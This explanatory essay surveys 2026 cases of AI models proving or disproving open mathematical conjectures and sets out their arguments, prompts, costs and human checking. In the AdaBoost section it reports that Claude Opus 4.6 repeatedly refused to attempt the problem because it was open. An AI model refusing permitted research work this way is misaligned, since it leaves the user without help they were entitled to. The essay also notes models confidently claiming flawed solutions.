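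In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter version of the proof in which one can check the condition by hand. They build a tower from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, whose group has five generators and at most five relations. Forcing the prime 101 to split adds one more relation, for a total of at most six, which is below the required 25/4. The model had used many splitting primes, but after reading its proof, Will Sawin of Princeton saw that high powers of a single one would suffice.

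### What people did with the disproof

The shorter version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The extra factor, meaning the amount by which the bound exceeds *n*, reaches 2 only when *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014. Ignoring constant factors, the extra factor then reaches 2 at about 2 × 10²¹ points.

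Others improved the exponent within days, several of them with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a page that tracks the record, lists the best value as 1.0358, from late May, and marks it unverified. Sawin also showed that this method cannot exceed about 1.243, so closing the gap to 4/3 needs a different idea.

The What's new post describes an easier construction, found with Anthropic's model Mythos, that gives a weaker result. It uses only square roots of ordinary primes and no Golod–Shafarevich towers. Its exponent still falls to 1, but more slowly than the exponent in Erdős's bound. Levent Alpöge's one-page disproof along these lines would have fully answered OpenAI's prompt, which concerned only that exact bound. According to *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a group of AI systems directed from a single session turned that page into a Lean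 proof in one working day.

The full Lean proof of the stronger result has 1.2 million lines, most of which have little to do with the new argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of 14,831 lines that assumes two older theorems about symmetry groups. Another system's version makes the same two assumptions and has about 33,000 lines. Judging by these, the model's contribution accounts for roughly 1% to 3% of the full formal proof, and the rest is background that human readers accept from the literature.

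Mathematicians have also applied the idea to other problems. Smithsonian magazine reports that Bloom, Sawin and colleagues used similar techniques on the sum-product conjecture, which Erdős posed in the 1970s. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) applies number fields to a question about points and lines. Its author credits GPT-5.6 Pro with the decisive new idea, which improved an exponent from 4/5 to 2/3, the best possible.

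### Why nobody had found it

Bloom writes in the paper by Alon and colleagues that a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough class field theory to finish. Few people met all four conditions.

Sawin adds a mathematical reason. The natural first step is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed number system and let the grid grow. Every such system gives Erdős's bound to leading order, so nothing in the calculation suggests that the choice of system matters or that a sequence of them is worth trying. Jacob Tsimerman of Toronto had looked for a counterexample in a family of number fields of bounded size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but that setting is hard to control and often produces no result.

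Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to rebuild it. He proposes very few for this disproof, namely to look for a counterexample, generalise the known construction, and let the number fields grow while the primes stay bounded. Gowers first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent reading the model's. She adds that no such group had a reason to form.

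I find it hard to dismiss the result on these grounds.

The prompt contained none of Gowers's hints, so the model had to supply them all itself. Arul Shankar, who studied the model's chain of thought, noted that the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample, and that it worked quickly through many ideas before it reached the right one and developed it methodically. The public has seen only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought.

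### The cycle double cover conjecture

A cycle in a graph is a closed loop along its edges that visits no point twice. A cycle double cover is a collection of cycles that uses every edge exactly twice. For example, the outlines of a cube's six faces form a cycle double cover because each edge of the cube borders two faces. Several mathematicians conjectured in the 1970s that every graph has a cycle double cover unless it has a bridge, an edge whose removal disconnects part of the graph. Graphs with bridges are excluded because no cycle can pass through a bridge.

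In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* is three pages long, including references.

An older result shows that it is enough to consider graphs in which exactly three links meet at every point. The proof starts from another known theorem, that the links can be labelled with three bits each, never 000, so that the three labels at any point add up bit by bit to 000 when 1 + 1 counts as 0. For example, the labels at one point might be 001, 010 and 011.

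The new step replaces each label with a pair of triples that differ by that label. At this point the pairs could be {000, 001}, {001, 011} and {000, 011}, so every triple that occurs there occurs exactly twice. If the same holds at every point of the graph, the links whose pairs contain a given triple form separate cycles, because each point has either none or two of them. The eight triples give eight families of cycles, and each link belongs to exactly two families, so together they form a double cover.

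The difficulty is that the two ends of a link may require different pairs. Adding the same triple to all the pairs at a point keeps the local pattern intact, so we can vary the triples to try to make the ends agree. Whether all the ends can be made to agree depends on a system of linear equations, which has a solution unless a certain sum is odd. The model showed that this sum counts each selected link twice, once from each end, so it is always even.

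Noga Alon told Scientific American that the conjecture had received considerable attention and that the proof was surprisingly short. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggested that a reputation for difficulty keeps people away from a problem, so it stays open.

### Eight hours, or just under one

OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* is much longer than the unit distance prompt, though they share some phrasing, including the warning about partial progress. It lets the model run up to 64 agents at once. Under its rules, most agents should not know which approach is currently favoured, and an approach that stalls at a lemma as hard as the conjecture is blocked until someone has a new mechanism for it. Other agents try to refute each candidate proof, using a checklist of likely mistakes.

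The prompt also instructs the model not to return when its approaches fail, not to report that the problem is open, and to spend "at least 8 hours on this before even thinking of returning".

There is only weak evidence for Scientific American's claim that this encouragement was the secret of the success. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* puts the run at just under an hour, far short of the eight-hour minimum. With 64 agents working, that hour could still amount to dozens of hours of effort, and the instruction may have kept some of them going. Sutherland thinks most of the prompt serves to make the model put in the effort, but this is an expert's impression, and OpenAI has published no run of the same prompt without the encouragement.

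The instruction to assume that a complete affirmative proof exists may have mattered more. On Gowers's measure, the first hint an expert would want is whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and this instruction gave the model that hint. Nobody knew at the time that the assumption was true, and if the conjecture had been false, the same prompt would have sent 64 agents looking for a proof that did not exist. The prompt also lists about ten kinds of approach to explore, including "flow formulations", and the labelling that starts the proof is a flow. That seems a small clue at most, since the theorem about flows was decades old and well known to specialists.

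### Erdős Problem 1196

Liam Price's best-known success came in spring 2026, when he used GPT-5.4 Pro on Problem 1196. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {4, 6, 9} or the set of all primes. Each member *a* has weight 1/(*a* log *a*). The problem asks whether the total weight of a primitive set with smallest member *x* is at most 1 plus an error that tends to 0 as *x* grows. Jared Lichtman, a specialist in such sets, had earlier proved an upper bound of about 1.399.

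A commenter copied Price's prompt into a forum thread started by pr337h4m, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. In the prompt, Price forbids internet searches, calls the task a test of "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", and asks for a full proof or disproof, without mentioning that the problem is open. The model worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds.

Earlier arguments, going back to Erdős in 1935, compared the multiples of the members. The model instead worked down from numbers to their divisors, using the identity, familiar from the study of primes, that the logarithm of a number is the sum of log p over every prime power pᵏ (k ≥ 1) that divides it. For example, the prime powers dividing 12 are 2, 4 and 3, so log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3.

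Dividing both sides by log 12 turns the terms into probabilities. A random walk starting at 12 divides by 2 with probability 0.28, by 4 with probability 0.28 and by 3 with probability 0.44, then repeats the procedure from the result. Each number in the walk divides the one before it, so a walk contains at most one member of a primitive set.

These walks can be combined into a flow coming down from very large numbers, with an amount 1/(*n* log *n*) passing through each number *n*. For large *n*, the flow arriving from the multiples of *n* almost exactly matches the flow leaving *n*. The total flow that crosses below any large threshold is close to 1. No walk passes through two members of a primitive set, so if all the members lie above the threshold, the flow through them cannot exceed that total, and their weights add up to at most about 1.

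Price did not steer the model, but its write-up was poor, and specialists had to work out what the argument was. Lichtman and Tao then shortened it. Without readers who knew the subject, the idea might have been missed.

### A hypergraph problem that several models solved

In March 2026 Price and Kevin Barreto had obtained a construction from GPT-5.4 Pro for a problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's earlier collection. A hypergraph is a set of points together with some groups of those points. The problem concerns the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point lies in at least one group and, for any selection of groups, at most *n* points lie in exactly one selected group.

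For *n* = 2, the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} allow three points. Choosing one group gives a count of two. Choosing both also gives two, because point 2 lies in both and so isn't counted. The number of points in the known general construction grows a little faster than *n*, and the task was to beat it by a constant factor.

Epoch AI later gave the problem to other models in its own harness, and several solved it, including models from Anthropic and Google. The solution therefore did not depend on a lucky run or on Barreto and Price's way of prompting, and the problem was within reach of that generation of models generally. There is no such comparison for most of the famous conjectures, although OpenAI (2026) reran the unit distance problem with varying amounts of computing to measure its models' success rate.

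### Three days on a quantum conjecture

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 was also largely automated, but it came from a long run of a research system. The conjecture is that if a low-degree polynomial whose inputs are bits always has a value between 0 and 1, and that value varies noticeably over random inputs, then at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. For example, no bit has a noticeable influence on the average of a million bits, but that average hardly varies because it is nearly always close to one half.

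Such polynomials describe the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading a limited number of bits. If there is always an influential bit, an ordinary computer can read the most influential one, then the next, and soon predict that chance. In that case, quantum computers cannot use exponentially fewer reads than ordinary computers on most random inputs.

The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence ran its system with an unreleased Anthropic model, and that the proof appeared on the third day. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote that experts had gone through it and understood it. A system that runs for days decides what to retry and what to drop, much of which would be the prompter's work in a dialogue.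 The result is good evidence about the model and the harness together, but weaker evidence about the model alone than the unit distance answer.

### What "no human help" leaves out

People chose the problem in all these cases. OpenAI found the unit distance proof while running its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and no comparable result was announced for the others. Daniel Litt, in the paper by Alon and colleagues, observes that the best autonomous results so far have come from models attempting whole lists of problems and solving some of them. The problems that get reported are therefore partly selected afterwards, according to which ones the model solved.

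The number of runs is usually missing too. The ten Astra results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 were on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and the company published Lean proofs. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that OpenAI's $2,000 figure uses GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices. At Astra's prices, the same tokens would cost about twice as much.

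Failed attempts can cost far more in total than successful ones. Astra's 14 successful attempts on Bloom's list of Erdős conjectures cost $326 on average, but total spending was at least $44,000 for each conjecture settled. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the difference was similar for the ten results. Wood makes the same point about the unit distance proof, which doesn't show readers the cases where a model claimed a proof and was wrong.

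People or AI graders also select which output to present. For some problems in First Proof's opening batch, people at OpenAI chose the best of a few attempts. For the unit distance problem, an AI grader sorted the attempts. This removes the human from the selection, but readers still see only one answer and not the other attempts.

Checking is the part of the work that people have handed over to models least. Litt quickly convinced himself that the unit distance proof was right, partly because he already knew the towers it uses. Victor Wang, who also examined it, thinks the process went smoothly because the digested argument fits in a few pages. He suspects that fewer of the mathematicians would have been willing to spend the time if it had been longer.

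## Dialogues that found a construction or a counterexample

In three collaborations published in 2026, a person replied to the models as they worked, over periods ranging from about an hour to two weeks, whereas the models that settled the unit distance and cycle double cover conjectures got no replies. The write-ups of the three collaborations quote or describe what the models tried, including the failures, so readers can largely tell who supplied which idea.

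### Three cycles through a cube of points

Stanford computer scientist Donald Knuth came across the first problem while drafting a part of his work *The Art of Computer Programming* on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed paths that visit every point of a graph exactly once. The graph in this problem has *m* × *m* × *m* points, each labelled with three numbers *ijk* between 0 and *m* − 1. Three one-way arcs leave each point, and each arc raises a different one of the numbers by 1, with *m* − 1 going back to 0. For *m* = 3, the arcs from 021 lead to 121, 001 and 022. The task is to divide all the arcs into three Hamiltonian cycles for every *m* above 2.

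Knuth had solved the case *m* = 3, which has 81 arcs and needs three cycles of 27 points. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for *m* from 4 to 16, so a general solution probably existed, but nobody had one. In February 2026 Stappers gave the problem, in Knuth's wording, to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about three weeks earlier. Knuth (2026) describes this in *Claude's Cycles*.

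Stappers added one standing instruction, which required Claude to record the outcome of each test program in a file called plan.md before starting the next. Knuth's account of the search follows that log, which numbers the explorations from 1 to 31.

### Thirty-one explorations

Claude first restated the problem as assigning one of six possible orders to every point, since the three cycles must leave each point by different arcs. Simple formulas for the order failed. A brute-force search for *m* = 3 would have been too slow, with 6²⁷ (about 10²¹) combinations to cover. Claude then built one Hamiltonian cycle from a zigzag pattern, removed its arcs and tried to split the rest into two more cycles, but this also failed.

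Exploration 15 regrouped the points into *m* layers by *s*, the remainder when *i* + *j* + *k* is divided by *m*. Every arc raises *s* by 1, so every path passes through the layers in turn and returns to layer 0 every *m* steps. Park (2026) explains in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* that a path visits all *m*³ points if and only if its returns to layer 0 cover all *m*² points there, which makes a rule much easier to analyse.

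At first, the regrouping led only to solutions for individual values of *m*. In exploration 18, an exhaustive search in the new coordinates solved *m* = 3 in a tenth of a second. In exploration 20, Claude solved *m* = 4 by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end. It then ran larger annealing searches, and concluded after exploration 25 that they could find individual solutions but no general construction, and that it would need "pure math".

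Exploration 27 came close to a solution. Claude took one Hamiltonian cycle and rotated the coordinates to get two others. For each *m* from 3 to 9, all three visited every point, but they shared arcs at 3(*m* − 1) points, all in one layer. For *m* = 9, that is 24 of 729 points. Two explorations later, Claude proved that no repair of this kind could work.

The model then went back to its solution for *m* = 4 from ten explorations earlier and found that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. In exploration 31, it used this pattern to write a program that gave correct cycles for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, about an hour after the session began.

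Stappers mostly supervised during that hour. He restarted Claude when it stopped on random errors, losing some earlier search results each time this happened, and had to remind it to update the log after every two or three programs. Knuth mentions no mathematical hint from Stappers for the odd case.

### The rule and Knuth's proof

The rule specifies which coordinate each cycle raises at a point:

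| Layer | Condition | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0 | *j* = *m* − 1 | *i* | *j* | *k* |
| *s* = 0 | otherwise | *k* | *j* | *i* |
| 0 < *s* < *m* − 1 | *i* = *m* − 1 | *k* | *i* | *j* |
| 0 < *s* < *m* − 1 | otherwise | *j* | *i* | *k* |
| *s* = *m* − 1 | *i* = 0 | *k* | *j* | *i* |
| *s* = *m* − 1 | otherwise | *j* | *k* | *i* |

Every row contains *i*, *j* and *k* once each, so no two of the three cycles share an arc. It remains to prove that each path is a single cycle through all the points.

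For *m* = 3, the first cycle starts at 000. Here *s* = 0 and *j* is not 2, so *k* rises, giving 001. Now *s* = 1 and *i* is not 2, so *j* rises, giving 011. Now *s* = 2 and *i* = 0, so *k* rises, giving 012. The three numbers add up to 3, so *s* is 0 again, and since *j* is not 2, *k* wraps around from 2 to 0, giving 010. The next two steps lead to 020 and 021. At 021, *s* = 0 and *j* = 2, so *i* rises, giving 121.

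Stappers ran Claude's program for every odd *m* from 3 to 101, and it produced a perfect decomposition every time. The largest case has 1,030,301 points. These tests are strong evidence but cannot cover every odd number, and Claude had not supplied a proof, so Knuth wrote one himself.

Knuth's argument for the first cycle starts from the fact that *i* changes only when *s* = 0 and *j* = *m* − 1. The path therefore has to visit all the points with *i* = 0 in one block, then those with *i* = 1, and so on. While *i* = 0, each trip through the *m* layers raises *k* by 2 and *j* by *m* − 2. If *m* is odd, steps of 2 reach every value of *k*, and the path covers the whole block. If *m* is even, they reach only half of the values and the rule fails. In the later blocks, *k* advances by 1 per trip, or in the last block *j* does, so the path covers those blocks whether *m* is odd or even. Knuth proved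 the other two cycles correct in a similar way.

He also measured how unusual the rule was. For *m* = 3 there are 4,554 ways to split the arcs into three Hamiltonian cycles. About one in six of these (760) extend to every odd *m* by a rule that depends only on whether each of *i*, *j* and *s* is 0, *m* − 1 or in between. Success was therefore fairly likely once someone knew to look for a rule of that form, and most of Claude's work went into finding the form.

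Within a week, a correspondent found a simpler rule by pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under this rule, given in *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, the choice depends only on *s* and on whether *j* is 0 or *m* − 1. The rule is one of the 760 on Knuth's list, and he remarked that he would have found it himself had he looked through them all carefully.

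### What happened to even *m*

Claude found solutions for *m* = 4, 6 and 8 but found no pattern in them. When Stappers asked it to continue after the odd case, it got stuck and eventually could not write and run its test programs correctly, so he stopped. On March 2 he tried again for about four hours, much of which Claude spent speeding up its searches instead of looking for a construction. Stappers suggested a constraint solver from Google's OR-Tools, which found individual solutions within seconds, but these still did not lead to a general rule.

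Other people settled the even case within days. Ho Boon Suan got a program from GPT-5.3-Codex that handles even *m* from 8 upwards, and tested it for every even *m* up to 200 and for some values up to 2,000, where the graph has 8 billion points. He then asked GPT-5.4 Pro to prove that the program always works. It produced a 14-page proof, and he did not have to edit it. Keston Aquino-Michaels, working with GPT and Claude, found a much simpler rule for even *m*. The latest version of Knuth's note, dated March 16, reports these results in its postscripts, although a sentence in the main text still describes the even case as open. Meanwhile, Kim Morrison had formalised Knuth's proof for odd *m* in Lean.

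Park independently proved the result for every *m* ≥ 3, also with a Lean formalisation, and identified one reason why even *m* is harder. In the simplest split, arcs in the first family always raise *i*, those in the second raise *j*, and those in the third raise *k*. Each family then consists of *m*² separate loops of *m* points. An obvious way to join the loops is to exchange arcs between two families around a closed alternating chain. For odd *m*, five such exchanges are enough.

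When *m* is even, no number of exchanges can turn the plain split into three Hamiltonian cycles, because exchanging arcs never changes the combined parity of the three families. Each family is a permutation of the points, which is even or odd depending on how many swaps of two points it takes to build. A loop with an even number of points is an odd permutation. The plain split has an even number of such loops in each family, so its combined parity is even. Three Hamiltonian cycles are three odd permutations, so their combined parity is odd.

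In September, Park's *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (2026) extended the theorem from three coordinates to any number, for every *m* from 3 upwards. The limit on *m* is needed because a split is impossible with three coordinates and *m* = 2. Google (2026) listed "Knuth's Cycles Conjecture" among the open problems that its agent teams had solved by August 31, but if that is the three-coordinate problem, it had been closed since March.

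Knuth reports on his web page *Recent News* (2026) that GPT-5.4, coached by Stappers and Tomas Rokicki, found three improvements to one of his notes from 2020.

### Does AdaBoost always cycle?

The second collaboration studied a question about AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classification rules into a strong one. Each training example has a weight. In each round, the algorithm picks the rule with the largest edge, which is the total weight of the examples the rule classifies correctly minus the total weight of those it gets wrong. It then raises the weights of the examples the rule got wrong and lowers the others, so that the rule is right on exactly half of the total weight.

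Suppose there are three examples and three rules, and each rule is wrong on a different example. Starting from weights of 0.191, 0.309 and 0.5, AdaBoost picks the rule that is wrong on the first example, because that example has the lowest weight. The new weights are 0.5, 0.191 and 0.309. The second round changes them to 0.309, 0.5 and 0.191, and the third restores the starting weights, so the cycle repeats.

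In 2012 Cynthia Rudin, Robert Schapire and Ingrid Daubechies asked whether AdaBoost's weights on the training examples always approach a finite cycle. They assumed that, however the examples are weighted, some rule has an edge above a fixed positive amount. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample and documents how two models and a person found it.

Wang took the question from SolveAll, an online collection of open research problems, and first gave three models a single prompt each. Claude Opus 4.6 regularly refused to attempt it because the problem was open. Gemini Deep Think often claimed solutions with errors that the other models could spot at once. GPT-5.4 Pro made the most sophisticated attempts but did not solve the problem, even when urged to continue in the same conversation.

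### A solver, a critic and a director

After about ten failed attempts, Wang divided the work between two models. GPT-5.4 Pro, the solver, wrote proofs or partial results. Claude Opus 4.6, the critic, read the accumulated attempts in a fresh conversation each time, summarised what they had established and proposed what to try next. Wang copied text between the two web interfaces and decided which proposals to pursue.

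The early summaries recommended simpler special cases, none of which led to progress. Around the fifth summary, the critic ranked the earlier work by usefulness. It noted that many attempts had assumed the wrong condition, one that any problem can be made to satisfy by adding an example that every rule gets right. It called a complete classification of problems with four rules a dead end, because the number of cases grows without limit as rules are added. It also reported that in computer scans of problems with up to seven rules, AdaBoost had always ended in a cycle, one of them 219 rounds long. It recommended four directions, all aimed at proving that AdaBoost always cycles.

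GPT-5.4 Pro could not find that proof, but its reply contained the idea that decided the question. Two AdaBoost problems can be combined into one so that in each round only the one with the larger edge moves. If each converges to its own cycle, and the logarithms of their convergence rates have an irrational ratio, the order in which the two take turns never repeats, so one such pair would be a counterexample.

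The critic's next summary recast the problem as a choice between constructing such a pair and proving that AdaBoost always forces the ratio to be rational. The critic judged that claim "likely false in general". Until then, almost all the effort had gone into proving the conjecture.

The solver's first attempts after this summary still followed Path B, and Wang told it to pursue the disproof instead. Several counterexamples then failed. One used two copies of the same five-example problem and started them on two special curves, so that one copy approached its cycle faster than the other. From almost any other start, both copies would have approached at the slower rate, making the ratio of the logarithms 1. The version that worked removed an example from one copy, so that the two copies' rates differ by design.

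### How the counterexample works

The first small problem, A, has four examples and four rules. The second, B, is A with one easier example added. The combined problem has one example for each pair of an A example and a B example, 20 in total, and eight rules, one more than in the largest scan. Four of the rules depend only on the A half of a pair and four only on the B half.

Both problems approach the same ten-round cycle. Each turn lasts five rounds, and the problem further from the cycle moves next because it has the larger edge. A turn multiplies the moving problem's distance from the cycle by about 0.307 for A or about 0.452 for B, and leaves the other problem's distance unchanged.

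Suppose A starts at distance 1 and B at 0.9, in some small unit. A moves and drops to 0.31. B then moves twice, dropping to 0.41 and then 0.18, before A moves again and drops to 0.09. Continuing this way gives the order A, B, B, A, B, A, B, B, A. The two distances have to shrink at the same long-run rate, so A's long-run share of the turns is log 0.452 divided by (log 0.307 + log 0.452), or about 40.3%.

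If the order of turns eventually repeated, the share would be a ratio of whole numbers, and some power of A's factor would equal some power of B's. Each factor is a root of an irreducible polynomial with whole-number coefficients. The roots of A's polynomial multiply to 1/2, and those of B's multiply to 1. If a power of A's factor equalled a power of B's, some power of 1/2 would therefore equal 1, which is impossible, so the order never repeats.

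One of the weights also switches between two values each time A takes a turn. If the weights approached a cycle, A's turns would fall into a repeating pattern. They don't, so the weights cannot approach a cycle.

### Checking it took longer than finding it

The models produced the construction in roughly two weeks, from more than a hundred prompts. Wang took over a month to verify it. Wang prompted both models to criticise the argument in fresh conversations and passed the objections back to GPT-5.4 Pro, repeating this until the reviews no longer contained false alarms. The models still missed gaps and ambiguities that people found.

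A program now checks sixteen finite statements, including those about the polynomials, the rates and the margins by which each rule wins. It uses exact fractions, so rounding errors cannot affect the result. A second program rechecks the main inequalities in another algebra system, which guards against a bug in one library. Both programs follow the same specification, however, so neither would catch a mistake in it. The argument from these finite facts to "never cycles" is in ordinary prose that a person has to check, and the paper has no Lean proof.

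The first version also used an impractical 10³⁰ examples, because the question specifies equal starting weights and Wang met that condition by duplicating examples in proportion to the weights the argument needed. In later conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, a search found starting weights that are simple fractions. AdaBoost then takes 140 exactly computed rounds to come close enough to the cycle for the argument to apply. This cut the number of examples to 2,500, and the same conversations simplified much of the proof.

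Saved conversations from the original work contain 133 prompts to GPT-5.4 Pro and 64 hours of response time. Constructing and refining the counterexample took about half of that time, much of it in repeated passes to get from the first candidate to a statement that the checking program could verify. Wang estimates that the output would have cost about $1,250 at API prices. This excludes Claude, the later models and all the human work.

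### Balanced Latin squares

In the third collaboration, the result came from an unplanned question. A Latin square is an *n* × *n* table in which every symbol appears once in each row and once in each column. Researchers use Latin squares to lay out field trials, where it helps if each pair of treatments is about equally far apart across the trial. The distance between two rows is the total number of columns the symbols move from one row to the other. Between the rows 1234 and 2413, symbols 1, 2, 3 and 4 move 2, 1, 1 and 2 columns, so the distance is 6.

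The average distance between rows is always *n*(*n* + 1)/3, and a square is perfectly balanced if every pair of rows has that distance. When *n* has remainder 1 after division by 3, the average is not a whole number, so perfect balance is impossible. The imbalance of a square is the total amount by which its row distances differ from the average. Nobody knew the smallest possible imbalance for these sizes.

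Xia, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Neurosymbolic Collaboration for Mathematical Discovery*, reconstruct the work from logs of about fifteen sessions over five days. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, ran in a terminal with a computer algebra system, a Rust search program and a simulated annealing program.

The original aim was a formula for perfectly balanced squares, but the first phase did not produce one. The Rust program listed all 672 permutations that generate such squares by cyclic shifts for *n* = 12, and the algebra system searched them for structure. For sizes from 3 to 17, it found an algebraic pattern only at 3 and 5.

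In the second phase, the researcher changed the question without prompting from Claude. The exhaustive search had found nothing for *n* = 18 within an hour, and zero imbalance is impossible for a third of all sizes. The new aim was to determine the smallest imbalance for those sizes.

### A parity constraint in the data

The third phase took about an hour. For *n* = 13, the average distance is 60⅔, so the distance for each of the 78 pairs of rows must differ from it by at least 1/3. The imbalance is therefore at least 26, but the best square that annealing found had an imbalance of 69.3.

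Claude looked for the reason in the distances and noticed that all of them were even. It then proved that this holds in every Latin square. The difference between two whole numbers has the same parity as their sum, so the distance between two rows has the same parity as the sum of the column numbers that the symbols occupy in both rows. Each row uses every column once, so both rows contribute the same sum, and the total is even.

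The even distances nearest to 60⅔ are 60, which misses by 2/3, and 62, which misses by 4/3. Because the average is fixed, the imbalance is smallest when 52 pairs are at distance 60 and 26 are at 62. It is then 52 × 2/3 + 26 × 4/3 = 69⅓, the value annealing had reached. The general lower bound is 4*n*(*n* − 1)/9. Claude checked it against all 576 Latin squares of order 4, where the smallest imbalance is 16/3, equal to the bound. The square with rows 1234, 2413, 4321 and 3142 attains it.

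Xia and colleagues think a person would have been unlikely to notice the parity constraint without looking for it. They may be right, but the proof takes a few lines, and most mathematicians would have looked for a reason if they had seen a result more than twice the expected bound. The researcher's new question led to the comparison between the result and the bound.

### One reviewer in four

The fourth phase, formalisation, exposed two errors. Claude's first draft of the proof claimed the bound for all Latin squares but relied on a property of circulant squares, in which each row adds 1 to every entry of the row above. Claude sent the draft to four frontier models in parallel, and one of them spotted the problem. The repaired proof uses only the parity constraint and the fixed average. The other error, confusing a permutation with its inverse in the construction, surfaced while Claude was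 writing the Lean proof of about 340 lines.

The same review also contained a new construction from inverses modulo a prime, with a confident but false claim that its imbalance would grow no faster than *n* to the power 2.5. When Claude computed the imbalance, the exponent was about 3.6. Xia and colleagues report that, throughout the project, the other models were reliable at criticising proofs but not at proposing anything new.

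In the last phase, Claude searched for squares that meet the bound, in which every distance is one of the two even numbers nearest the average. Annealing found one for every eligible *n* up to 52, each within two and a half minutes. Earlier searches had not reached the minimum even for *n* = 10. The lower bound holds for every eligible *n*, but it is known to be the exact minimum only up to 52, because it remains open whether such squares exist for every larger eligible *n*.

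### Cheap tests, written failures and changes of goal

In the two faster successes, Claude could test each candidate with little computation. To test a rule for Knuth's problem, a program follows three paths and counts the points. For *m* = 11, each path has 1,331 steps. The imbalance of a Latin square takes even less work to compute. Claude could try an idea, get a definite result and move on without waiting for a person.

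Simulation could not establish whether a candidate worked for AdaBoost. A run that has not repeated after a million rounds might still start repeating later, and the scans of small problems had pointed to the wrong answer. Wang therefore needed a proof to know whether a candidate worked, which is probably one reason the project took weeks instead of hours. Another is that AdaBoost was a more intricate problem.

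All three kept a written record of failures and used it. Claude solved Knuth's problem by rereading a solution it had logged eleven explorations earlier. Wang's critic started from a blank conversation each time, so it depended on the saved attempts. In the Latin square project, Claude began each session by reading a file that listed the failed algebraic constructions with the instruction "do not retry". It had that file at the start of the session in which it found the parity constraint.

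People changed the direction of the work only by changing its goal. Wang redirected the solver from a proof to a disproof, and the Latin square researcher replaced the question. Claude changed its method many times in the hour it spent on Knuth's problem, without prompting from Stappers. Wang observed that GPT-5.4 Pro could attack a conclusion from many angles but struggled to switch to the opposite one.

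That difficulty may be partly due to how the task was worded, since the critic's early summaries directed the solver towards a general proof. In its unit distance prompt, OpenAI asked for a proof or a disproof without favouring either, and the model spent most of its effort on the disproof without anyone redirecting it.

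## Dialogues that built a proof or a bound in optimisation

A program can check whether three paths cover a cube of points, but it cannot run an algorithm on every convex function. A simulation can therefore refute a claim about all convex functions but cannot prove it, so researchers who took such questions to a model had to find the errors by reading its arguments.

### Raising a step size from 1/*L* to 1.5/*L*

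Gradient descent looks for the lowest point of a function *f* by repeatedly stepping against the slope. Each new point is the old one minus η times the gradient, where η is the step size. The standard theory assumes that *f* is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and that its gradient changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. Gradient descent then converges for any step size below 2/*L*.

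Three researchers had recently asked a finer question: for which step sizes does each step lower *f* by no more than the step before? This can fail when the step size is large. Let *f*(*x*) be −*x*/2 for negative *x* and *x*²/2 − *x*/2 otherwise, so that *L* = 1. Starting at 1.5 with η = 1.8, gradient descent moves to −0.3 and then to 0.6. The values of *f* are 0.375, 0.15 and −0.12, so the first step lowers *f* by 0.225 and the second by 0.27.

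The first version of their paper proved that the improvements never grow if the step size η is at most 1/*L*, and that they can grow if η exceeds 1.75/*L*. On August 20, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro that version and asked it to improve the 1/*L* condition without adding assumptions. After 17 minutes and 35 seconds, the model returned a proof that covers every step size up to 1.5/*L*.

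The proof combines three standard inequalities. Let *g* be the gradient before a step, *g*′ the gradient after it, and Δ = *g*′ − *g*. The first step gains at least η*g*·*g*′ + |Δ|²/(2*L*), and the next gains at most η|*g*′|². Subtracting the second bound from the first and applying the third inequality, −η*g*·Δ ≥ |Δ|²/*L*, shows that the first gain exceeds the second by at least (1.5/*L* − η)|Δ|², which is nonnegative if η is at most 1.5/*L*.

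The second version of the human researchers' paper had already proved the rule for every step size up to 1.75/*L*, which closes the question. Bubeck chose the paper because it already had this stronger result, and he wanted to know whether the model could have sped up the work. He checked its reasoning trace to make sure it had not searched the web. GPT-5 Pro's bound of 1.5/*L* covered two-thirds of the gap between the bounds in the two versions. Its proof refines the argument in the first version, while the human proof of 1.75/*L* needs a clever weighting of several inequalities. In the collection by Bubeck and colleagues, he estimates that some experts could have found the 1.5/*L* proof in hours and most in a few days. He adds that OpenAI's internal models, which can think for a few hours, derived 1.75/*L* without seeing any version of the paper.

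This was the first paper Bubeck tried, so he did not pick it from among failed attempts. The case was also easy for a reader, because the proof fits on a page and needed no correction.

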